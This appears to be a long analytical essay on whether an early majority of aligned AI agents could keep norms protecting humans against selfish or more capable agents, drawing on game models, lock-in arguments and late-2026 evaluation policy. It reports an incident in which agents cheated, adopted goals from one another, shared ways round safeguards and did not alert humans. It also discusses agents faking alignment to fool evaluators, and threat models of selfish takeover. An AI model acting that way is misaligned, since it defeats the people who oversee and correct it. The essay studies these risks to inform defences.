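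Training may also have taught the agents to listen to one another. OpenAI says in its post on the incident that it let agents delegate work and communicate in a fraction of cases but kept most of them isolated. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that this kind of training could explain why agents treated requests on the board much like instructions. If so, the population was unusually open to persuasion from the start.

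There is still evidence that agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from one coordinating agent, directly or through others. That coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The threshold model gives every agent the same influence, so it would miss the effect of a single agent that organises hundreds of others. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment behind the incident.

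The incident is weak evidence about what would happen to an aligned majority. Many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found the board, and all of them had similar tasks, so a discovery that helped one could help the rest. Agents with different models, employers and goals would have fewer reasons to join, and the attack might harm some of them. No group on the board punished participants or shut them out, so the case is closer to a majority of altruists who trade with everyone than to a majority of enforcers.

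Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI for their investigation, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They found that it made errors and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. The investigation's counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives.

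Chassang reads the incident as a spread of ideas and suggests that access to resources and visible successes helped deviant agents win others over. The farming game leaves out this kind of spread to keep the analysis simpler, so the proofs about norm enforcers and pragmatic enforcers don't cover agents that change their minds after hearing from a violator. To protect the norm, an enforcer has to read a partner's principles before it can refuse to trade, and reading them could persuade it to become a violator too.

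## What a head start can secure against later, more capable agents

The agents in the models discussed so far differ in their principles but not much in their abilities. An early majority would also face newcomers that run on better AI models, more hardware or both, and its numbers might then matter little.

### What the majority should be a majority of

Aligned agents can be a large majority by number and still hold less than half of the computing power. If 95 aligned agents have one unit each and five selfish agents have 20 units each, the aligned agents make up 95% of the population but have only 95 of the 195 units, or about 49%.

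In Chassang's farming game, an agent's ability to reproduce depends on its resources. For real agents, the nearest equivalents are computing power, wealth and capability. Computing power limits how many copies can run at once. An agent can use wealth to buy computing power and electricity, or to buy out a competitor. Capability determines how well an agent uses its other resources, and is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

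The right measure of a majority also depends on the threat. Exclusion from trade depends on the goods and services the majority controls, while persuasion depends on how many agents a message reaches. A cyberattack requires capability but perhaps very little wealth.

A small extension of the farming game, which is an illustration and doesn't come from Chassang, shows how far a head count can go wrong. Suppose that a selfish newcomer harvests 1 + a units whenever an enforcer harvests one. If enforcers make up a share x of the farms and send a fraction s of their beer to humans, an enforcer's fitness is still (1 − s)x, but a newcomer's is now (1 + a)(1 − x). The two are equal at

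x* = (1 + a)/(2 + a − s)

With equal productivity (a = 0), this is the original tipping point. For enforcers that share a tenth of their beer, it rises as follows:

| Newcomer's harvest, compared with an enforcer's | Share of farms that enforcers need | Share of the total harvest that those farms grow |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 53% | 53% |
| 2 times | 69% | 53% |
| 10 times | 92% | 53% |
| 100 times | 99% | 53% |

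The last column is constant because, at the tipping point, the newcomers' combined harvest is always 1 − s times the enforcers', however many farms grow it. Enforcers can therefore hold 92% of farms but only a bare majority of output, so a developer that wants to know whether its majority is safe should measure its share of output. This result assumes that farms meet one-to-one at random. If productive farms attracted more than their share of trading partners, newcomers could win from a smaller base.

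More productive violators could also get around exclusion by offering enforcers more in a trade. Suppose an enforcer values the beer from a trade at 1 and its aversion to the partner's type at −2. A newcomer that harvests ten units could keep nine and offer the enforcer one extra unit, which would be just enough to make it accept. Chassang's game has no side payments, so the problem doesn't arise there. A constitution that forbids such trades whatever the newcomer offers would avoid the problem, as long as agents apply the rule literally.

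### How quickly a lead wears out

The smaller a newcomer's starting share, the larger the productivity advantage it needs. Against enforcers that share a tenth, a selfish type that starts with 1% of the farms must be about 89 times as productive as they are, compared with 17 times at 5%, about eight times at 10%, and less than three times at 25%. A head start therefore protects well against a single rogue copy, but much less well against a company that can switch a tenth of the market to its new model in a month.

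How soon a newcomer could reach such an advantage depends on the pace of progress. Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that a cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year, which suggests that any particular set of models will quickly be out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that the productivity of the newest agents doubles every year while the enforcers never upgrade. Newcomers that start at 10% would overtake the enforcers after about three years, or three to 12 cycles. Newcomers that start at 1% would need about six and a half years.

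If the enforcers upgrade too, what matters is the gap between the two sides. One such gap separates the leading closed models from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A person who wants a selfish agent can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer has no way to recall it. But an early majority might equally consist of agents on cheap open-weight models, with the newcomers on the latest closed ones. The table gives the share of farms that enforcers need in each case, again with yearly doubling and s = 0.1:

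| Gap between the two sides | Enforcers have the newer models | Newcomers have the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48% | 57% |
| 6 months | 44% | 61% |
| 12 months | 36% | 69% |
| 24 months | 22% | 82% |

If productivity doubled every four months, a 12-month gap would matter far more, and enforcers would need 90% of the farms, compared with 12% under slower doubling. These doubling times are assumptions. Tests of AI capability mostly measure which tasks an agent can complete, and nobody knows how a better score translates into faster growth of the agent's own resources.

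Upgrading to a new model also risks losing the norm, because the same constitution can produce different behaviour in different models. Willis and colleagues found this with selfish and collective instructions.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A majority doesn't have to be more capable than its rivals if it can do whatever they do. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) makes this precise by assuming that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for.

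The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano applies the assumption to an argument by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and the other 99% is split evenly among 99 groups of humans and AI systems acting for them. Each group has as many resources as the unaligned AI and can copy its strategy, so none should expect to end up with less than it does. If the total amount of influence is fixed, the unaligned AI can expect about 1% of it and humans about 99%. A large majority would then keep roughly its initial share without having to exclude anyone.

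Chassang's pragmatic enforcers do something similar while they are rare, when they behave exactly like selfish farms.

Christiano also lists ways in which the assumption could fail. They include these:

- Alignment may be difficult enough that the AI systems humans can trust are less capable than the ones they can't.
- Values may drift as each generation of systems builds the next.
- Humans are fragile. They need food, air and a habitable planet, so an AI can threaten them in ways that they can't return.
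- An AI may be better at persuading humans than humans are at persuading it.
- A reckless party that is willing to risk destroying everything may win concessions from parties that aren't.
- The 99 groups may fail to coordinate, while copies of one AI act together.
- People care about things other than long-run influence, and spend resources on them.

Fragility and recklessness undermine Taylor's argument most directly, because the argument treats the total as fixed. A war that leaves everyone with less can still be worth starting for the side that loses less.

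The last item is close to the problem of sharing. If the 99% spend only a tenth of their resources on competing for influence and the 1% spend everything, the 1% end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano expects a difference like this to give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, which would leave the basic argument intact. But in the farming game, aligned agents lose resources every round. An aligned majority of 99% that loses a tenth of its resources once still has 98.9% of the total. If it grows 10% more slowly in every generation, without enforcement, its share falls to half in about 44 generations. The argument therefore seems to need aligned agents to postpone most of their generosity, or to be generous in ways that use very few resources.

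Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, objected in a discussion of the post that even a one-time loss could cost humanity much of the future's potential value. Dai's larger objection was that AI systems that defer to people inherit their mistakes. If a person can't understand a subtle strategy, an AI that follows that person's wishes may be unable to copy it from a rival without that limit. Christiano replied that people can give broad instructions, such as asking an AI to acquire flexible influence while keeping them in control, and that this AI would know as much as unaligned AIs about which resources are useful. Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described deferential AI as following much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment.

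Dai and Christiano agreed more on how to use the assumption. Dai suggested that it works better as a goal, since researchers can try to make it true, and Christiano said he would welcome a better name for that goal. Christiano also worried that some people won't try. If enough of them hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, a 99% majority could shrink without any rival outcompeting it.

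### How little concern for others might cost

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that an expanding population can care about others while giving up almost nothing. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies available to it, and only then use its resources for what it values.

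In the meantime, the caring civilisation's probes have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman estimated that these might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow its travel by perhaps a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the caring civilisation would fall about a hundredth of a light year behind the selfish one, far less than the effect of random differences in the distances between stars.

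The expansion of space puts all but a finite region out of reach, so selection has only a limited time to act on a handicap this small. In an infinite universe the handicap would still matter, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that whoever controls much of the initial frontier could control much of the final territory, if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought self-control would be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

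Sharing can also become less of a burden on Earth if the norm promises humans a fixed amount of output instead of a fixed fraction. If humans need ten units from an AI economy that produces 100, the agents give up 10% of their output. Once the economy produces 10,000 units, they give up 0.1%. The agents give up the largest share at the beginning, when the majority is trying to establish itself.

In the farming game, having agents share 0.1% of their beer instead of 10% lowers the tipping point only from 52.6% to 50.03%, because enforcers still lose every trade they refuse. Against a newcomer that is ten times as productive, the same change lowers it from 92% to 91%.

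A smaller loss of growth from alignment helps much more when detection is weak. In the earlier example, where alignment reduced growth by 5%, a 10% chance of detection was too low for any tipping point. If alignment reduces growth by 0.1% and nothing else changes, the tipping point is 35%, and some majority can hold as long as the chance of detection is above 0.25%.

If following the norm slowed agents' growth by one part in a trillion, selection would take trillions of generations to erode a 99% majority, even without enforcement. Other forces would act long before then. In a population of a million, such a small difference in growth would matter far less than chance, and the norm's survival would depend on how often agents lose it through mutation.

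Postponing generosity also makes it harder to check. During the expansion, a probe that will later create happy lives behaves exactly like one that has lost the instruction to do so. Enforcers would have to read the probes' instructions to tell them apart. People who need food this year can't wait for the expansion to end, so Shulman's argument works better for distant beneficiaries than for the humans an early majority is supposed to protect.

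### Exact copies and machine-enforced rules

Digital agents could avoid much of the drift that affects living populations. A computer can compare copies of a file and repair any differences, and Shulman expected this to make consequential mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth. If ten stored copies each have a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and somebody replaces lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20, assuming the losses are independent.

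Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether events this century could shape the very long run, recounts how *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, builds an enforcement system on this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. A dominant government or coalition that wanted to preserve a constitution could proceed in four steps:

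1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give it the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building military and police systems that obey the constitution and turn to the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goals.

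Forethought compares the last step to asking the dead framers of the American constitution what they meant. This step remedies the problem in Chassang's simulation, where farms copied their constitutions accurately but also rewrote them every round. With a stored original, somebody could have noticed that a sharing principle had become a principle about seeds.

The same system could work without a single world power. One country could use it within its borders. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its weights much better than anyone can now.

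Forethought also expects some of the usual causes of upheaval to weaken. AI leaders wouldn't die, and whoever designs the next generation could choose its values. New inventions would no longer upset the balance of power at what the essay calls technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. In the extended farming game, a newcomer could have no productivity advantage at that point (a = 0), so a majority would only have to hold out until then.

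A short period of control might be enough to secure lasting control. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for this, giving the example of a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. The strategy's success depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. For illustration, if the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10%, the government will almost certainly lose power eventually, and has only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

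An early lead might also grow by itself. If two groups grow at the same constant rate, a lead of 100 to 90 stays the same in proportion. But Forethought expects growth to accelerate when AI improves AI, so a small lead could become decisive. For example, if each group's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, then by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only about ninefold, and the leader is about 12 times as large. The advantage goes to whoever leads when growth accelerates, which might be a small group of capable agents rather than the aligned majority.

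### Replies to the case for lasting lock-in

The argument for lock-in is less settled than this list of mechanisms might suggest. The "most important century" essays relied on the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but their writer admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that the discussion was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since worked out the case in much more detail, but it still depends on technology that doesn't exist.

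Critics also point out that almost nothing in history has lasted. Forethought replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This argument shows only that lasting stability is possible. Forethought estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by only about a third this century.

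The essay's best historical example is the United States constitution. Forethought suggests that the country's founders may turn out to have preserved some of their values for an extremely long time, because liberal ideas in the constitution have lasted for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". But the constitution originally protected slavery, and later generations amended and reinterpreted it. A norm of protecting humans could likewise remain recognisable while protecting them much less. In Chassang's simulation, many constitutions kept some language about humans but stopped sharing.

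A majority that only makes exact copies of itself never becomes more capable, so it falls behind newcomers that improve. If it upgrades instead, the old version has to judge whether a more capable successor still has the right goals. Humans who evaluate AI face much the same problem, and Harris's model shows how selection under those conditions can favour successors that make a good impression. Storing the original helps only if it can ask the successor the right questions and recognise a false answer.

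If the first AGI misunderstands the constitution, every stored copy will have the same misunderstanding and will approve of successors that share it.

### When a majority has to become a single authority

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Riedel later used it to define the strongest kind of lock-in, in which an AGI singleton has values that don't change. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world government and a set of global norms that include effective means for their own enforcement. A population of norm enforcers that could stop every serious threat would therefore count as a singleton, even with no individual agent in charge.

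Excluding violators from trade may be enough to protect the norms, without giving any agent authority over another. This works only if violators need to trade with the majority, enforcers can recognise violators, and the majority keeps up with new models and holds a share of output above the tipping point. A newcomer's advantage then has limited effect.

To stop a violator that needs no trading partners, somebody has to control the computing power, energy or land it depends on, or be able to disable it by force. Finding hidden violators requires inspection, but an agent that has agreed only to trade has no reason to let strangers examine its weights. If anyone with enough hardware can build an agent that is far more productive than the rest, the majority has to limit who may build what. All of these powers work badly if they stop at the edge of the majority's territory, because a violator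 could move elsewhere, and this creates pressure for an authority that covers everyone.

Force doesn't always lead to centralisation. Forethought describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that even weak groups can keep what they have. This may be true of star systems because they are so far apart. An aligned group with 60% of the resources could then keep them indefinitely without controlling the other 40%, so it wouldn't need to reach a tipping point. But it couldn't protect humans who lived under somebody else's control. The initial division of resources would matter a great deal, because nothing later would correct it.

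Forethought is also wary of concentrated power. The people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. Any world government would lack the outside competition that has often forced governments to change. If an aligned majority became a single authority with slightly wrong principles, there would be no rivals left to show that other principles worked better.

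A single authority also gives up the protection of independent groups. Suppose that each of ten groups has a 1% chance per year of a fault that turns it selfish, and that the rest can restore the norm unless at least four fail in the same year. If the faults are independent, four or more groups will fail in the same year about once in 500,000 years. A single authority with the same 1% risk would last about 100 years on average. To match the ten groups, it would need a yearly risk of about two in a million, and no outside group could repair the damage if it failed.

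## What this implies for deploying AI agents

An early majority would come from ordinary product decisions: which AI model runs an agent, who can read its instructions, whether it may edit them, and which other agents it deals with. In models of how norms persist, each decision affects the norm's chance of surviving, though the evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### What developers can choose

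The share of aligned agents matters most if those agents also enforce the norm, because otherwise a larger share only delays the norm's decline. With enforcement, better detection can make up for a smaller share. In the earlier example, where enforcers recognise 20% of violators and the tipping point is 70%, aligned agents with 60% of the market will lose. To avoid this, they could win another tenth of the market or raise detection to 25%, which in this illustration lowers the tipping point to 58%. Most models of enforcement contain some threshold like this, so its existence is fairly well supported, but its position is not, and a target such as 70% or 90% would be a guess.

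The idea that agents' rules need to be visible has the firmest theoretical support, since norm enforcers can't refuse to deal with violators they don't recognise. Chassang points out that, unlike with people or animals, designers can choose whether others can observe an AI agent's preferences. A developer could publish the agent's instructions, have its operator sign a copy, and pay an outsider to confirm that the running agent uses that copy. It is much less certain that this would work, because different models act differently on the same instructions.

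Limiting how freely agents can rewrite their lasting instructions may be the most effective choice, because rarer mutation greatly lengthened the wait for a selfish takeover in the earlier illustration. In Chassang's simulation, notes about seeds could crowd out commitments to humans. Putting the commitments in a separate file that the agent can't edit would prevent this with almost no downside. Limiting rewrites seems clearly helpful, but how much it would help with real agents is unknown. An agent's notes can also change its behaviour even if its principles stay the same.

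How quickly outside agents gain share may matter more than whether they are allowed in at all, because a selfish type that starts with a larger share needs a smaller productivity advantage to overtake the enforcers. A marketplace could therefore limit any new type of agent to a few percent of trade until it has built a track record. This advice rests on an illustrative extension of a single model, and a cap works only where somebody runs the marketplace.

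Exclusion also works only if the other agents have something valuable to withhold, such as computing power, payment services or specialised skills. Developers could help keep agents dependent on one another by deploying specialists instead of agents that can run a whole business alone. But customers tend to want agents that finish a job without help, so commercial pressure probably works against deploying specialists.

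### Lessons from bacteria and insurgents

Chassang's practical proposals come from comparisons with bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics and with insurgents who hide among civilians. The proposals are informed suggestions, because neither the proofs nor the simulations test them.

Agents can pass on a way around a safeguard in a file or a prompt, much as resistant bacteria can pass their resistance to other species on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Chassang concludes that laboratories that experiment on agents under weak security leave everyone else worse off, because they teach those agents how to survive. Developers should instead plan for early detection. Once they find serious misalignment, they should contain the agents, trace every file those agents created or opened, and block other agents from accessing those files.

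This last step might work better for software than for medicine, where nobody can recall a plasmid once it has spread. Engineers can delete a message board, but the step would still fail if developers had already trained a new model on the transcripts.

Chassang also wants independent oversight of deliberate stress tests. Medical researchers sometimes expose microbes to antibiotics under controlled conditions to learn how resistance might develop, and biosafety committees review such risky work. AI laboratories could register dangerous experiments with an independent body. Requirements for containment, logging, access control and incident reporting would become stricter with the capabilities an experiment might produce, even if it started with a harmless model. Drills that keep enforcers in practice are also stress tests, so a majority that relied on them would need the same precautions.

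The World Health Organization classes some antibiotics as reserve drugs, for use only when other treatments are inadequate. Chassang suggests a similar reserve for AI, in which the models available for monitoring and intervention stay more capable than the agents in wide use. Those agents then can't adapt in advance to the systems that may have to stop them. But nobody learns how the reserve models behave at scale, and their owner gives up the revenue from selling them and gains a good deal of power by keeping them.

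No central monitor can watch every interaction among millions of agents, so Chassang proposes training agents to recognise problematic behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and explain it to humans or other agents. The idea comes from the comparison with insurgencies. Governments that fight them depend on civilians for information, and civilians are more willing to provide it when the government gives them security and useful services. In the Hugging Face incident, a few agents considered alerting a human but none did, so developers would also have to give agents a way to report and make reporting part of their job.

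Even unreliable reporters could be useful in large numbers. Suppose that ten agents deal with each violator and that each has a 10% chance of reporting it. Then 65% of violators will be reported at least once. If each agent also wrongly reports an innocent partner 1% of the time, nearly 10% of innocent agents will be reported too. Requiring two reports cuts that to about 0.4%, but cuts detection to 26%. As with shared lists of violators, this works only if the agents judge independently.

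### Rewards have to come before control ends

Under the timing condition in Lo and Zhao's model, governments and developers must have help that favours aligned agents in place by the time humans stop controlling which agents spread.

Recovering from a missed deadline can take a long time. In the earlier example where humans help all agents equally, a 99% aligned majority falls to about 37% in two human generations. Suppose humans then targeted their help, giving aligned agents a growth advantage of 1% per AI generation. The aligned share would need about 515 AI generations, or ten human generations, to return to 99%. With a 5% advantage, it would need about two human generations. If the aligned type had died out, help could not bring it back without new mutations.

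The condition follows from the mathematics of selection, so it is well supported wherever growth decides which agents spread. The deadline is harder to apply because control may end in software development years before it ends in medicine, possibly without any public event to mark it. Since control can end at different times in different sectors, a government could lift controls in one small market, keep the power to restore them, and check whether rewards alone keep the agents there aligned.

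Such a trial would need new evidence about the agents' conduct. Lo and Zhao assume that agents that spend resources to look aligned can fool the evaluators who control deployment, but not the humans who later decide whom to help. If the same evaluators used the same tests for both decisions, humans would end up helping the impostors. Evidence from customers, accident records and audits of past work would be harder for an agent to prepare for.

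### Trade-offs in building a majority

Putting one model in most places is probably the quickest way to build a large majority, but it also means that one fault can affect every aligned agent. Splitting the majority among several models helps only if each group is small enough. Suppose that aligned agents make up 80% of the population, that they need 66.7% to survive, and that each model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that turns all its agents selfish. These illustrative figures assume that the models fail independently and that the population recovers fully between years:

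| Models that share the 80% equally | Aligned share after one model fails | Failures in one year that end the majority | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 70% | 2 | 0.27% |
| 16 | 75% | 3 | 0.05% |

Four models are worse than one in this example, because any of the four could fail and take the majority below its tipping point. With eight, the majority survives any single failure. No model should therefore run more agents than the majority can lose without falling below the tipping point. There is good evidence that shared failure matters, since copies of one model already fail together, but nobody knows the tipping point, and so nobody knows how many models are enough. Models from different companies may also share faults because they share training data or learn from one another's outputs.

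Releasing a model quickly can win customers but leaves less time for testing. Outside evaluators often used to test only the finished model, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Delaying a release for safety does not remove those risks if the company keeps using the model in-house.

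Developers may lose less of their lead by waiting than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for six months longer, their followers would have less to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates compare countries, not aligned and selfish agents, but they weaken the argument that developers must release quickly to keep their position.

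Racing to establish good behaviour can also make competitors move faster. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are commercially possible and competitors adopt them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that a company in second place could still set an example. The same objection applies to anyone who hurries to build an aligned majority.

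Excluding agents that have no record also shuts out harmless newcomers, which may include a small developer's new agent. One compromise is to trade with newcomers on a small scale first. Suppose that each new agent's first ten trades are a tenth of the normal size and that enforcers exclude any violator they recognise. An honest newcomer then gives up the equivalent of nine full-size trades, once. If enforcers have a 50% chance of recognising a violator in each trade, only about one violator in 1,000 gets through the trial period, so relaunching under a new name gains it very little. If the chance is 10%, about 35% get through. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that a selfish agent can't behave well for exactly ten trades and then stop.

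### Whether anyone should aim for lock-in

Agents that strictly enforce a norm shut out agents that follow a corrected version of it, along with selfish ones. For example, "Send half of the beer to humans" doesn't specify which humans should get it. If the first agents sent that half to their owners and people later wanted a fairer division, agents that followed the new division would spread only if they started with more than half of the population. People have changed their minds many times about whose interests count, and they haven't settled whether AI systems have any. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so a norm's persistence isn't evidence that it is a good one.

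An early majority also gives power to whoever writes its rules. A company whose constitution governs 80% of agents decides which businesses those agents refuse to deal with, and a business they exclude may have nobody else to sell to. Even if the company wrote the rule to protect the public, it would be tempted to count its competitors as violators. If several companies agreed on a shared list of businesses to exclude, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a boycott.

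The main reply is that declining to lock in a norm doesn't keep every option available. In Chassang's model the all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable, so a society that refuses to entrench protections may end up stuck without them. Some protections also seem unlikely to need revision, such as rules against killing people or stopping them from shutting down an AI system. The strength of this reply depends on how likely selfish agents are to take over without locked-in norms. If human buyers keep selecting agents that treat people well, as Boudry and Friederich expect, there is less reason to accept the risks of a permanent rule.

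A middle position makes a few protections permanent and leaves the rest open to revision. In the German constitution, for example, two thirds of both legislative chambers can amend most provisions, but no majority can remove the protection of human dignity. For AI agents, the permanent part could mainly protect humans' ability to change the rest. Enforcers would then accept a partner whose rules differed from their own if a digital signature proved that the difference came from an approved amendment.

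Requiring a signing body to approve amendments separates deliberate change from drift. Suppose that any revision has a 1% chance of damaging the norm and that nobody repairs the damage. With one reviewed amendment a year, the chance that the norm has been damaged reaches 50% after 69 years. If agents rewrote the norm every day, the chance would reach 50% after 69 days. However, the signing body becomes an attractive target, and a bad amendment would reach every group at once. Introducing amendments to a tenth of agents at a time would limit the damage, provided that agents using the old and new versions kept trading with each other.

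### What companies were doing in late 2026

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. They meet only part of Chassang's condition, because a trading partner needs to know which text governs the particular agent it is dealing with. That text includes the operator's instructions, which operators often keep private.

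Identity schemes serve a different purpose. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, agents publish a "card" that lists their skills and how to connect to them. The card helps agents find partners, but it doesn't show whether a partner shares with humans or whom it refuses. Disclosure law is mostly about informing people. The EU's AI Act requires many systems to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, but not which rules the AI follows.

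Progress on outside inspection has been faster. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR staff have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

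OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, carried by Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

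The terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes show what the evaluators will look for. Six people from Apollo have four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

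Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The initial assessments cover training and internal use, so they could improve the agents a population starts with but would reveal little about how those agents change after release. The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding the work.

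Others want to slow development down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November.

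The sequel proposes a law for frontier developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, although Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

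A waiting period would give people time to check whether a new model had kept its predecessor's norms before it shaped the next one. Added to a three-month cycle, the short end of Lo and Zhao's range, a 90-day wait would double the length of a generation, while a 14-day wait would add about 15%. Amodei argues that rules must be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. But his proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it wouldn't stop a smaller operator from releasing thousands of selfish agents built on an open-weight model.
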